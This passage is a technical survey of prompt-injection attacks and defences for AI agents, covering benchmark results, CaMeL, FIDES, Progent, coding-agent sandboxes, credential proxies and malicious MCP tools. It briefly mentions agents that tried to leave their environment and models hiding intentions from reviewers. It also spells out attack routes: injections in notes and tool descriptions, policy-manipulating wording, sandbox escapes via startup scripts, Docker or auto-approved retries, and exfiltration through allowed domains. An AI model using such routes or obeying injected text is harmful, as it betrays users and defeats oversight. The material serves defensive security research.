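Attack success rates then fell quickly. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, by hugobowne, reports that in April 2026 single attempts against Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 0.1% of the time on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, and that the rate stayed near zero when attackers had a hundred attempts. Claude models soon came so close to a perfect score that Anthropic stopped using the benchmark. TechFeed reports that its replacement, developed with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI, has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces.

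Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 use the replacement. OpenAI's most detailed recent figures are in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026).

| Model | Test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, one attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan, 1,130 attacks, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker, average per query | 0.21% |
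| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, 15 attempts | 8.5% |

The table has no row for Google because, as VentureBeat points out, the company gave no figure when it claimed at Gemini 3's launch that the model was more resistant to prompt injection. Google's safety report for the model described adversarial testing of other capabilities but not of prompt injection.

The two Gray Swan results at 15 attempts are the closest to comparable. Opus 5's apparent fourfold advantage deserves little weight because the sets of attacks differ in size and OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards enabled. The remaining rows measure different things. VentureBeat makes the same complaint about two earlier results: a robustness score of 0.963 against known attacks on one surface, and a 31.5% success rate for an adaptive attacker across 129 browser environments. The second test was far harder, which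 makes its apparently far worse result difficult to compare with the first.

Results for a single model can vary just as widely with the kind of work. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 0% attack success rate in coding over 200 attempts. VentureBeat reports that when the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and attacks succeeded within 200 attempts in 78.6% of cases. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. A buyer who saw only the coding result would greatly overestimate the agent's safety on a desktop.

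The coding result did not last, either. Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.8, a later model, did worse in coding than its predecessor, Opus 4.7. Digital Applied (2026) gives Opus 4.8's attack success rate as 2.09%, against 0.41% for the newer Claude Fable 5. Stronger test attacks may explain some of the change, but a zero in one round of testing need not hold in the next. Opus 5's browser result, no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3% at the 95% confidence level, even if the scenarios were a random sample of everything browser agents do.

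OpenAI trains its models against GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and also uses GPT-Red in its internal tests. In those tests, the failure rate on indirect injections fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, to 0.21% for Astra, an eighteenfold improvement. On Gray Swan's external attacks, it fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, or about threefold. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the pattern that the work on image classifiers would predict, in which training against a live attacker helps most against that same attacker.

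The 1,810 Gray Swan attacks that OpenAI used came from contests held in the first half of 2026, before Astra's release, so none were written for Astra. They make a large, recent and difficult test, but still a fixed one, so Nasr and colleagues' objection to fixed tests applies to them.

Automated attacks have also improved. In the 2025 contest, people did better than automated search, but OpenAI reports that GPT-Red has since found successful attacks against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. GPT-Red had not been trained on these scenarios. Such a tool gives a developer more and better attacks to train on, but an outsider who built something similar would no longer need several hundred talented volunteers to find attacks.

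### What a low rate is good for

OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", which Narisetty and colleagues quote as a concession by the industry. David C of the UK National Cyber Security Centre had already given much the same warning. In August 2025, security technologist Bruce Schneier said, "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

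The Decoder read the Opus 5 results differently in an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. A fall from 63% to almost nothing on one benchmark in under six months is hard to dismiss, even though the benchmark was fixed. Schneier's sentence described agents that failed far more often than the best ones do now, and the improvement is a reason for anyone who decided in 2025 that training was a dead end to reconsider.

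The two positions conflict less than they seem to, and OpenAI holds both. It expects injection never to go away, but reports stopping 99.79% of it in its own tests. No attack success rate, however low, can show that injection is solved in the way that SQL injection was, because it covers only the attackers in the test. When Anthropic reported a rate of 1% against an adaptive attacker, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described the figure as a meaningful risk and not a solved problem.

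Suppose a company's agents read 10,000 hostile messages in a year and obey them at the rates OpenAI measured internally. The older model would obey 377 of the messages and the newer one 21. That improvement may be enough if the worst outcome is a muddled calendar. If obeying one of the 21 could empty a bank account or publish the customer database, the company needs something that blocks the payment or upload even when the model has obeyed the message. A rule in ordinary code can do this, but Narisetty and colleagues say that independent adaptive tests of such rules have barely begun.

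The rate also applies only to a particular model, harness and kind of work. A company that connects a new tool or moves its agent from a terminal to a desktop no longer knows its rate, and a new version of the model needs a new round of testing with new attacks. Where the rate still applies, it can justify dropping approval prompts for frequent actions that are easy to undo.

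## CaMeL: enforcing security outside the model

CaMeL is a system-level defence that checks every tool call before it runs. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues published it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It builds on the dual-LLM pattern that Willison proposed in April 2023, in which one language model can act and a separate one reads the untrusted text. Microsoft's FIDES also uses this pattern to keep untrusted data out of the planning model's context, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026).

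### How CaMeL runs a task

The planning model sees the user's request but no outside data, including what the tools return. It turns the request into a short program before any tool runs. A second, quarantined model reads the untrusted text and extracts information such as an address, but it has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line and records where each value came from and who may receive it. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the policy for that tool and either makes the call or blocks it.

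Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and adds that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planning model might write this program, in which `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model:

```
notes    = read_file("meeting notes")
address  = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
title    = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes)
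document = read_file(title)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

If an attacker's instruction to forward the whole mailbox is hidden in the notes, the quarantined model may well obey it. But that model can only return text, which the interpreter stores as `address` or `title`. No line of the program forwards the mailbox, and the attacker cannot add one, because the planning model finished writing the program before the agent opened the notes.

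An attacker who can edit the notes could more simply replace Bob's address with their own. The notes then contain no instruction for a filter to find. The quarantined model correctly extracts the address, the interpreter runs the five lines exactly as written, and the document goes to the attacker. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes the same problem with an invoice, where an attacker's account number diverts the payment even though the user asked for every step. A parameterised query has the same limit, since it stops a username from changing the command but can't ensure that the username is correct.

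The provenance check closes this gap at the last line of the program. The record attached to `address` shows that it came from the notes, so anyone who can edit the notes could have chosen it. The record attached to `document` lists the people who may read it. A sensible policy for `send_email` would allow the email if the user typed the recipient's address or the recipient has permission to read the attachment. The attacker's address meets neither condition, so the interpreter refuses the call or asks the user to confirm it. If the attacker had instead changed the title so that Bob would receive the salary list, the same policy would stop the email as long as Bob has no access to that list.

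Provenance cannot distinguish Bob's real address from the false one, because both come from the same notes. If Bob does not yet have access to the document, this policy also blocks the email to his real address. A better program would look Bob up in the company directory, which the policy could treat as a trusted source. Someone has to anticipate such cases and write policies for every tool. Girrens and Wang point out that CaMeL's guarantee depends on each of those policies being correct and complete.

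### AgentDojo and the price of the protection

Most claims about system-level defences rest on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark that two of CaMeL's authors helped build. It simulates an office suite, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel service. It has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill whose details are in a file, and pairs them with attackers' goals in the same environment to make 629 attack cases. The agent calls the simulated tools, so a transfer changes the simulated account. Code checks separately whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's. In the standard attack, the planted text presents the attacker's goal as an important message.

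Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with OpenAI's o3 model, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and that no injection of the kind it targets succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. At these rates, a company that adopted CaMeL would lose about one in twelve of the tasks its agent now completes and pay almost three times as much for the model.

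That is a good trade for a security guarantee, but AgentDojo's tasks suit CaMeL's design. They take three or four steps on average, and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only six of the 97 require the agent to change its plan after seeing a tool's output.

### FIDES and Progent

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a Microsoft design. Information-flow control, an older technique, labels data and restricts where that data and anything derived from it may go. FIDES gives data an integrity label, either trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label that lists the permitted readers. A result made from several inputs gets the strictest combination of their labels, so a summary of a trusted file and an untrusted email is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan another, only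 Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them.

Two rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action only if trusted data led to the decision, and it may send information only to people who are allowed to read it. Under the first rule, an ordinary agent that reads a single stranger's email can't take consequential actions for the rest of the task, because the email makes its whole context untrusted. FIDES avoids this by storing the untrusted text in a variable and showing the planning model only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading the text, or have an isolated model answer a question about it.

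Costa and colleagues give the example of a request to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them asks for a meeting. The isolated model checks whether any email asks for a meeting, and the planner sees only its yes or no answer. A stranger's email can cause a false yes, but the answer has no room for an instruction. The isolated model then extracts the date and participants into another variable, which goes straight to the calendar. Unlike CaMeL's planning model, the FIDES planner chooses each step during the task, using whatever information the labels allow it to see.

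With GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an undefended planner and none against FIDES with its rules on. Averaged over the four environments, the share of tasks completed fell from 84% to 50%, a much larger drop than CaMeL's. The paper's headline figure, that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner, compares it with a planner working under the same rules, which completed 42%.

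Some of this loss should shrink as models improve. FIDES completed 41% of the travel tasks with GPT-4o, which often confused the variables, and 68% with o1, a stronger reasoning model. Other failures will remain with any model, because many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the first rule forbids.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent as it is and puts a check between it and its tools. A policy lists the permitted tools with conditions on their arguments, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize recent mail and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the policy expands to permit reading mail and posting. Once the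 agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy narrows to allow posts to that name only. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule permits sending email, so Progent blocks the call and the agent finishes the summary.

A language model writes these policies and proposes changes to them. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare each proposed policy with the current one. The new policy takes effect at once unless it permits something the old one forbade, in which case it needs approval. This happened with 6% of updates on AgentDojo. With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before.

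| | CaMeL | FIDES | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | One model writes the whole program before any tool runs | A model plans step by step and sees names in place of untrusted values | The existing agent plans as usual |
| What the code checks | Origin and permitted readers of each value | Trust label and permitted readers of each value | Tool name and arguments |
| Who writes the rules | Developers, for each tool | Developers, who also label the data sources | A model, for each task, plus any fixed rules |
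| Successful attacks on AgentDojo | None of the kind it targets | From 152 to 0 | From 39.9% to 1.0% |
| Tasks completed, undefended and defended | 84% and 77% | 84% and 50% | Little change |
| Fitting it to an existing agent | Rewrite the agent | Replace the planner | Add a proxy |

The CaMeL figures come from a different model than the other two, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Progent seems to offer the best tradeoff of the three, but it checks the value of a tool call's argument without recording where that value came from. In Bob's case, a model that writes the policy on the assumption that the address is in the notes would presumably permit any address found there.

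### Where the guarantee stops

The CaMeL paper demonstrates two working side-channel attacks on its own system. A side channel leaks information through the agent's behaviour instead of through the contents of a message. Suppose a program fetches a public web page only if a private file mentions a merger. The request contains nothing secret, so it passes a check on its contents, but whoever runs the web page learns about the merger from the request's arrival. One of the two attacks used this kind of indirect dependency, and in the other the attacker triggered an error. FIDES deliberately leaves the same gap open. Costa and colleagues say that closing it would in practice mean barring the agent from any call with publicly visible effects once it has used a tool that may read something secret.

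Every such design also depends on correct labels. Narisetty and colleagues note that these systems treat everything the user enters as the user's own words, so a stranger's text gets the user's authority when the user pastes it in. They add that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. The AgentDojo results avoid this problem because Costa and colleagues marked as untrusted every field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks targets. That makes for a clean experiment, but a company can't label its data this way because it doesn't know which fields future attacks will target.

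Another weakness of Progent is that a model writes its policies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool's output may lead the model to relax the rules when it updates them. Progent requires approval for any expansion of permissions to prevent this, but in their main experiment Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The 1.0% attack success rate therefore measures how well GPT-4o writes policies, not the guarantee that permissions can't expand without approval. No attacks succeeded when a person reviewed the policies and removed bad rules, and 2.5% succeeded when the initial policy was never updated.

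These systems also do little to stop attacks that only change the text the user reads. For example, an attacker can send an email that instructs the isolated model in FIDES to return an empty summary, and FIDES will deliver it to the user. Debenedetti and colleagues exclude such attacks from CaMeL's aims, as Shi and colleagues do for Progent. The exclusion is reasonable for an agent that moves money, but an attacker could also get a manager to approve a contract by doctoring a summary, without any forbidden tool call.

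When a rule blocks a legitimate action, the system usually asks the user for approval, but users approve too much, as Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands found. Judging by Progent's 6%, such requests can be rare, at least on short tasks. In Bob's case, the user would be asked whether to send the document to an unfamiliar address. They probably couldn't tell whether the address was Bob's, because if they had known it, they would have typed it in the original request.

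### When the attacker adapts to the rules

Attackers got past the classifiers and trained models by rewording injections, but rewording does not help against a rule about where a recipient's address came from. The attacker must reach the goal through calls the policy permits, or influence the policy itself. This ought to be harder, but until 2026 nearly all the evidence came from AgentDojo's fixed attacks.

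Narisetty and colleagues tried an adaptive attack on Progent. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as both the agent and the policy writer, and ran the first eight user tasks from three of AgentDojo's environments. They wrote an injection that described the attacker's action as a routine step the user had already authorised, hoping the policy model would add it to the rules.

| | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack |
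|---|---|---|
| No defence, standard attack | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

Narisetty and colleagues' adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because making the injection sound routine also made the agent less inclined to act on it. They tried only one hand-written template, and in the office environment the small model ignored every injection even without a defence, so the result depends on the banking and Slack environments. They also sell security tools for agents built on this approach, though they list most of these limits themselves. Their figures for task completion and model calls are at least as informative as the attack figures. The agent completed far fewer tasks with Progent, whereas Shi and colleagues had found little change with GPT-4o, and each task took about fifteen times as many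 model calls.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, with ten defences and five models. The attacker is a language model that analyses which earlier injections worked and why the others failed, then writes a new one, for six rounds per target. It has information about the general kinds of defence in use but not about which one it faces. Against a GPT-4o-mini agent, switching from a fixed attack to this adaptive one raised the attack success rate from 0% to 28.0% for the classifier PIGuard and from 12.6% to 33.4% for another filter, DataFilter. Five defences had low attack success rates under the fixed attack, and Progent was the only one of them whose rate did not rise under the adaptive attack, which succeeded 7.7% of the time. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Progent reduced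 it by at most seven percentage points.

Ma and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how much the user's instructions left open. Against PIGuard, the adaptive attack succeeded in 17.3% of cases when the user had specified the action and its details, and in 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. An injection in such a document can pass for ordinary data because the agent is supposed to find its tasks there. Against Progent, the attack's success rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of task. On many of the open-ended tasks, Progent allowed only read-only tools, which stops the attack but will often stop the task too.

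This is the best evidence so far that system-level defences resist attacks better than filters. But the test was milder than the one Nasr and colleagues ran on the twelve model-level defences, where the attackers knew each design and had far more computing power. A determined attacker would probably spend less effort on wording and more on finding a badly written policy.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

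AgentDyn is Li and colleagues' answer to AgentDojo's simplicity. It has 60 tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life, with about seven steps and three applications each. In every task the agent has to revise its plan along the way, and also has to follow a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. With no attack under way, agents completed these shares of the tasks:

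| Model | No defence | CaMeL | Progent | DRIFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3% | 0% | 6.7% | 30.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51.7% | 0% | 25.0% | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 60.0% | 0% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.0% | 0% | 3.3% | 11.7% |

CaMeL also had an attack success rate of zero, but this is uninformative because it completed no tasks. Its program is final before the agent learns that it has to log in. Progent can change its policy, but with more than thirty tools available, the policy model kept making small mistakes, which accumulated over a long task until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. DRIFT, which starts from a plan and has a model judge departures from it, did better. Some of the researchers who wrote the test also designed DRIFT, so they knew its strengths well and may have had them in mind.

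CaMeL scored 0% on a benchmark for which Li and colleagues chose only tasks that a fixed plan cannot handle. They also told the agents not to ask for confirmation, which CaMeL relies on doing when a policy blocks a call. Its 77% comes from a benchmark where only 6% of the tasks need a new plan midway. A company considering such a design would want to know how often its own tasks need one. Paying invoices from known suppliers probably seldom does, but much of what people now hope to delegate to agents looks closer to the tasks Li and colleagues chose.

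### Repairs from 2026

Several later papers each fix part of this. Two concern agents that work across more than one request. In Girrens and Wang's example, the agent saves an invoice on Monday, and on Tuesday the user asks it to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". If the stored text goes back to the planning model, so does any instruction hidden in it. Their system, SPA, keeps the original label on everything it stores and shows later planners only a description of each item. It also tracks cases where data determines which branch of a program runs, which FIDES does not. On a version of AgentDojo with linked requests, 0.2% of attacks succeeded. Enforcing the labels lowered the share of tasks completed from 62.5% to 35.3%, so SPA worsens the existing loss of usefulness.

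In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a long session fills the model's context and the harness has a model summarise the earlier turns. In all 1,108 automatic summaries they recorded in the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, the harness mislabelled the summary as a user message, which is where Progent looks for the user's request. They tested a version of Progent that writes a new policy for each request, because a policy fixed at the start of a session let the agent complete only 12% of later tasks. In one experiment, the user had named the account for the rent, and an attacker's notice gave a different one. Policies written from the user's own words never permitted the attacker's account, but policies written from the summary permitted it in 91% of cases with one policy-writing model and 59% with another.

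To fix this, they authenticate each user message on arrival and give the policy writer those messages word for word, while the agent still reads the summary. No attacker's action succeeded in 40 attacked sessions. They also prove that when a system sees only text, the difference between a forged record and a genuine one limits how reliably it can reject the forgery. Improving the model can't remove this limit, which is the difficulty with Bob's address.

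Other papers give monitors like Progent the record they lack of where data came from. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, checks each field of a tool call separately, so that an error log may supply the path of a file to repair but can't mark a change as approved. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2026), in *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source*, assign each field to a single kind of source. If a user asks an agent to extract tables from a PDF and report them in a named code repository, the repository's name has to come from the user, whatever the PDF says. When they merged their four kinds of source into one, the checker wrongly accepted 94% of the events it should have refused. Both approaches should catch the changed address without requiring a complete plan in advance, which makes them the most promising answer to AgentDyn. Zheng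 and colleagues have not yet tested theirs against adaptive attacks.

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a small adaptive test of a similar system, in which none of 30 attempts to make the agent exceed its authority succeeded. The defence lowered the task completion rate by at most three percentage points. However, the tested version can restore some calls that its provenance check has blocked, and the full proofs cover only a stricter version.

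*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) gives the word "secure" a more precise meaning. It compares an agent with a hypothetical twin that follows the same plan under the same monitor but whose model never obeys injected text. The agent counts as secure if it leaks only what the twin would also leak. Using Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof, the paper shows that an agent meets this standard if its first read of untrusted content permanently removes its access to every tool an injection could call. The theorem assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the attacker sees the content and order of messages but not their timing.

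The timing of a message can leak information even when the user has approved its exact text. In one of Dongol's examples, the user approves a reply, and an injection tells the agent to send a private value instead. The monitor blocks this unless the private value equals the approved reply, in which case the message is sent one step early. An attacker who can see when the message is sent learns whether the two match. The proofs cover simplified agents rather than running products, and they exclude hijacking that leaks nothing, such as making the agent delete a file. Dongol also notes that a monitor that refuses every call would count as secure, so how much work the agent completes must be measured separately.

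None of these papers describes a commercial assistant that runs CaMeL's full design. Shi and colleagues experimentally connected Progent to OpenHands, a coding agent, and to two toolkits for building agents. Products have adopted smaller pieces, such as the limits on outbound requests in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. OpenAI has also given Codex a simpler filter than the one Fei and colleagues propose. When Fei and colleagues reconstructed OpenAI's filter, replayed records got past their version.

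## Coding agents: sandboxes, credentials and third-party tools

A coding agent reads a software project, edits its files and runs commands in a terminal. It can seldom write a complete plan in advance, as CaMeL requires, because it chooses each command after seeing the result of the last one. Two widely used products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, instead limit what a command can reach, whatever led the model to run it. Without such limits, a command has all the rights of the developer who started the agent. It can delete files or upload them to anyone, along with private keys, and the agent routinely chooses commands after reading documentation, packages and error messages written by strangers.

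### File isolation and network isolation

A coding agent's sandbox limits which files its commands can read or change (file isolation) and which servers they can contact (network isolation). The operating system enforces both limits, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux, and they also apply to any program that a command starts.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, the 2025 post that introduced Claude Code's sandbox, explains why a sandbox must restrict both file access and network access. A hijacked agent with open network access can send an attacker the developer's SSH keys, the files used to log in to other machines. Preventing the agent from changing files does not stop this, because it only needs to read the keys.

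If a sandbox blocks network access but lets the agent write to any file, the agent can add a line to the script that runs whenever the developer opens a terminal. The next time the script runs, that line runs outside the sandbox with full network access. A single careless exception can also let the agent escape. For example, a developer who lets sandboxed commands access Docker, a program for running software in containers, has in effect given them control of the whole machine.

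### One command, step by step

Suppose a developer on Linux has turned on Claude Code's sandbox and asks for a charting library. The model outputs a command to install one with npm, the standard package manager for JavaScript. Anthropic's documentation describes how Claude Code handles that command.

The harness first checks the command against the developer's rules and blocks it if a deny rule matches. Otherwise, in the sandbox's auto-allow mode, the harness starts npm without asking. By default, npm can write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. It cannot connect directly to the network, so its request for the package goes to a proxy, a relay program outside the sandbox that checks the requested server's name against a list of allowed domains. That list starts empty, so Claude Code asks the developer, who approves the package registry.

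Now suppose the package contains an attacker's installation script. When npm runs the script, it inherits the sandbox's limits. It can read the developer's SSH key, because the sandbox by default lets commands read nearly the whole disk, including credential files. But when it tries to send the key out, the proxy holds the connection and the developer sees a prompt about an unfamiliar server. The script also can't write to the terminal's startup file in the home folder or change Claude Code's settings in the project folder, since a command that edited those settings could grant itself permissions.

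The installation then fails, and the model may try to run it again outside the sandbox. These retries exist because some legitimate tools do not work inside the sandbox. In Manual mode, the developer sees a prompt marked "unsandboxed". But if the developer has a rule that allows all npm commands, that rule also approves the retry, and the attacker's script runs with full access and no prompt. A stricter setting disables these retries.

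The proxy can also let stolen data through, because by default it checks only the server's name and not the contents of the connection. If the developer has allowed github.com, the script could upload the key to a repository that the attacker owns. EchoLeak exploited the same kind of weakness by sending data through a trusted address that anyone could use.

### Approval fatigue

Before it had a sandbox, Claude Code asked for permission to run most commands. People who answer these prompts all day stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Anthropic reported in 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because commands run inside the sandbox no longer needed approval. The figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but a developer who sees fewer prompts is more likely to read each one.

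Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. Better evidence comes from an experiment with planted dangerous commands, in which testers refused about 17% early in a session and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests they do read when the question seems worth their time.

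Users also turn off permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's terminal version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any Python or Node script, which amounts to approving everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips the prompts. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same habits among OpenAI's staff. One example is a configuration file that always allowed Codex to start a second Codex with no sandbox and no approvals.

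Both companies now offer a second model that answers permission requests in the user's place. In Codex, it reviews only requests to go beyond the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate its effect with 10,000 actions, of which 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three, so the user was interrupted three times instead of 720. In tests on synthetic cases, the reviewer caught 99.3% of injections aimed at running remote code or sending data out, and 90.3% of cases in which the agent had overstepped without any attacker.

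Claude Code's version, auto mode, has a classifier review actions whether or not the sandbox is on. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode for two weeks at Anthropic's request. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, the share of Apollo's attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex's reviewer. These results are of little use for comparing the two reviewers, because the models account for nearly all of the difference. Even with no reviewer, the average success rate against Claude models was only 0.09%. OpenAI had also updated its reviewer before Anthropic published the results.

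Reviewers of this kind are model-level defences. OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead its reviewer into approving commands, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to provide deterministic guarantees. Their reviewer does not monitor what an agent does inside the sandbox, and a model that hides its intentions could make a request look harmless. These limitations matter for agents that try to leave their environment, as OpenAI's did in July 2026. The sandbox still limits the damage when the reviewer makes a mistake.

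### What each product protects by default

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox that is on by default, whereas Claude Code users have to turn theirs on.

| | Claude Code | Codex on the user's machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox around commands | Off | On |
| Network access for commands | Unrestricted; with the sandbox on, new servers need approval | Off |
| Reading files outside the project | Allowed | Allowed |
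| Reviewer of actions that need approval | A classifier, in interactive sessions | The user |
| Hiding credentials from commands | The user lists each one | The user configures it |

Codex comes closer than Claude Code to CISA's standard of secure by default. Anthropic has instead made auto mode the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, so a new user's first protection is a model's judgement. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of upkeep, because each new capability needs configuring. Docker, for example, does not work inside the sandbox.

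What happens when a sandbox or permission check fails depends on the setup. If Claude Code's sandbox can't start, commands run without it unless a setting makes the program exit. Employers can enforce both the sandbox and that setting on every developer's machine. On Linux and Windows, Codex used to let a command through when it couldn't determine whether a path was permitted. According to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (2026), an August 2026 release blocks the path instead, as Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults requires.

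In September 2025, Codex had no Windows sandbox. Wiesen recalls in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users had to either approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Codex has since added a Windows sandbox. Claude Code still has none for Windows itself, though its sandbox works in the Linux environment that Windows can run.

### Keeping credentials out of reach

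A coding agent usually works under its user's identity, which makes it the confused deputy that Hardy described. If each agent has its own account, a company can give it less access than its user has and can tell from the logs which of them took an action. Short-lived credentials limit the harm from theft, since a thief can do little with a token that expires within the hour and opens a single repository.

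It is safer if the agent never holds the real credential. In the web version of Claude Code, the program that sends code to GitHub has only a limited credential, which it presents to a proxy outside the sandbox. The proxy attaches the real token only after making checks, such as whether the code is going to the agreed branch. Codex's cloud version makes secrets available while it installs a project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts work.

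On a developer's own machine, Claude Code can give a command a placeholder instead of a real token. A proxy swaps in the token when a request goes to an approved server. The developer has to list every credential to protect, and the proxy must decrypt the traffic to make the swap. Anthropic still labels this decryption feature experimental. In August 2026, Codex began blocking the use of credentials in projects that the user has not marked as trusted (*Codex CLI v0.147.0*, 2026).

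Hiding a secret prevents copying but not misuse. A hijacked command without access to the GitHub token can still send GitHub a request to delete a repository, and the proxy will attach the token.

*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) tries to address both problems. When the agent reads an invoice, a gateway keeps the document and returns a short summary and a reference number. The number expires and works only for that session and for permitted destinations. To send the invoice on, the agent submits a request, and a policy engine approves that exact request. A separate program, the only one able to send anything, checks that nothing has changed since approval and then retrieves the document.

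Ma and Schmid's system leaked secrets in 3.2% of cases on AgentLeak, a benchmark for leaks through agents' answers and internal messages, compared with 94% for an unprotected agent. Faramesh, a rival system, stopped every attack on another benchmark but leaked as often as an unprotected agent on AgentLeak. This fits Ma and Schmid's argument that controlling an agent's actions does not protect secrets it has already read. Their system completed 61% of AgentDojo's ordinary tasks, against 70% for the unprotected agent, and the system's summaries still release some information by design.

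### Tools from other people

Many of an agent's tools come from outside companies and hobbyists through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools and supplies the tool descriptions that the harness gives the model.

An attacker can therefore also put an injection in a tool's description. In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this with a tool for adding two numbers. Its description contained instructions for the model to read the user's SSH key and pass it as an extra argument. A server can also present a harmless description for the user to approve, then change it later. A harness can guard against this by storing a fingerprint of each approved description and asking for approval again if the description changes.

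An MCP server's code is a separate risk. Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside its sandbox with the user's full access, so installing an unvetted one is like installing any other unknown program. Running all of Claude Code in a container confines those servers too. Codex always requires approval for a tool call that the server labels destructive, which helps prevent accidents but doesn't protect against a server that omits the label.

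An attacker may not need the user to install anything. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) cites CurXecute, a 2025 flaw in the code editor Cursor that let an injection create an MCP configuration and then run the attacker's code. Claude Code's sandbox now stops commands from writing to the equivalent file.

The email tool postmark-mcp shows how a trusted package can become malicious in an update. It let agents send mail through Postmark, a commercial email service, but the developer who published it had no connection to the service. Koi Security, which exposed the tool in September 2025, found that the first fifteen versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16 added one line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. The package had about 1,500 downloads a week.

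Pinning, which means installing one fixed version until somebody has reviewed the next, would have protected anyone who stayed on an earlier release, but it also delays security fixes until they are reviewed. An allow list restricted to servers from Postmark itself would have excluded the package, while one that approved postmark-mcp by name alone would have let the bad version in. Checking the tool's description for changes would not have helped if only the code had changed. Network isolation would not have helped either, because the same request to Postmark that delivered the email also sent the blind copy.

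### OpenClaw

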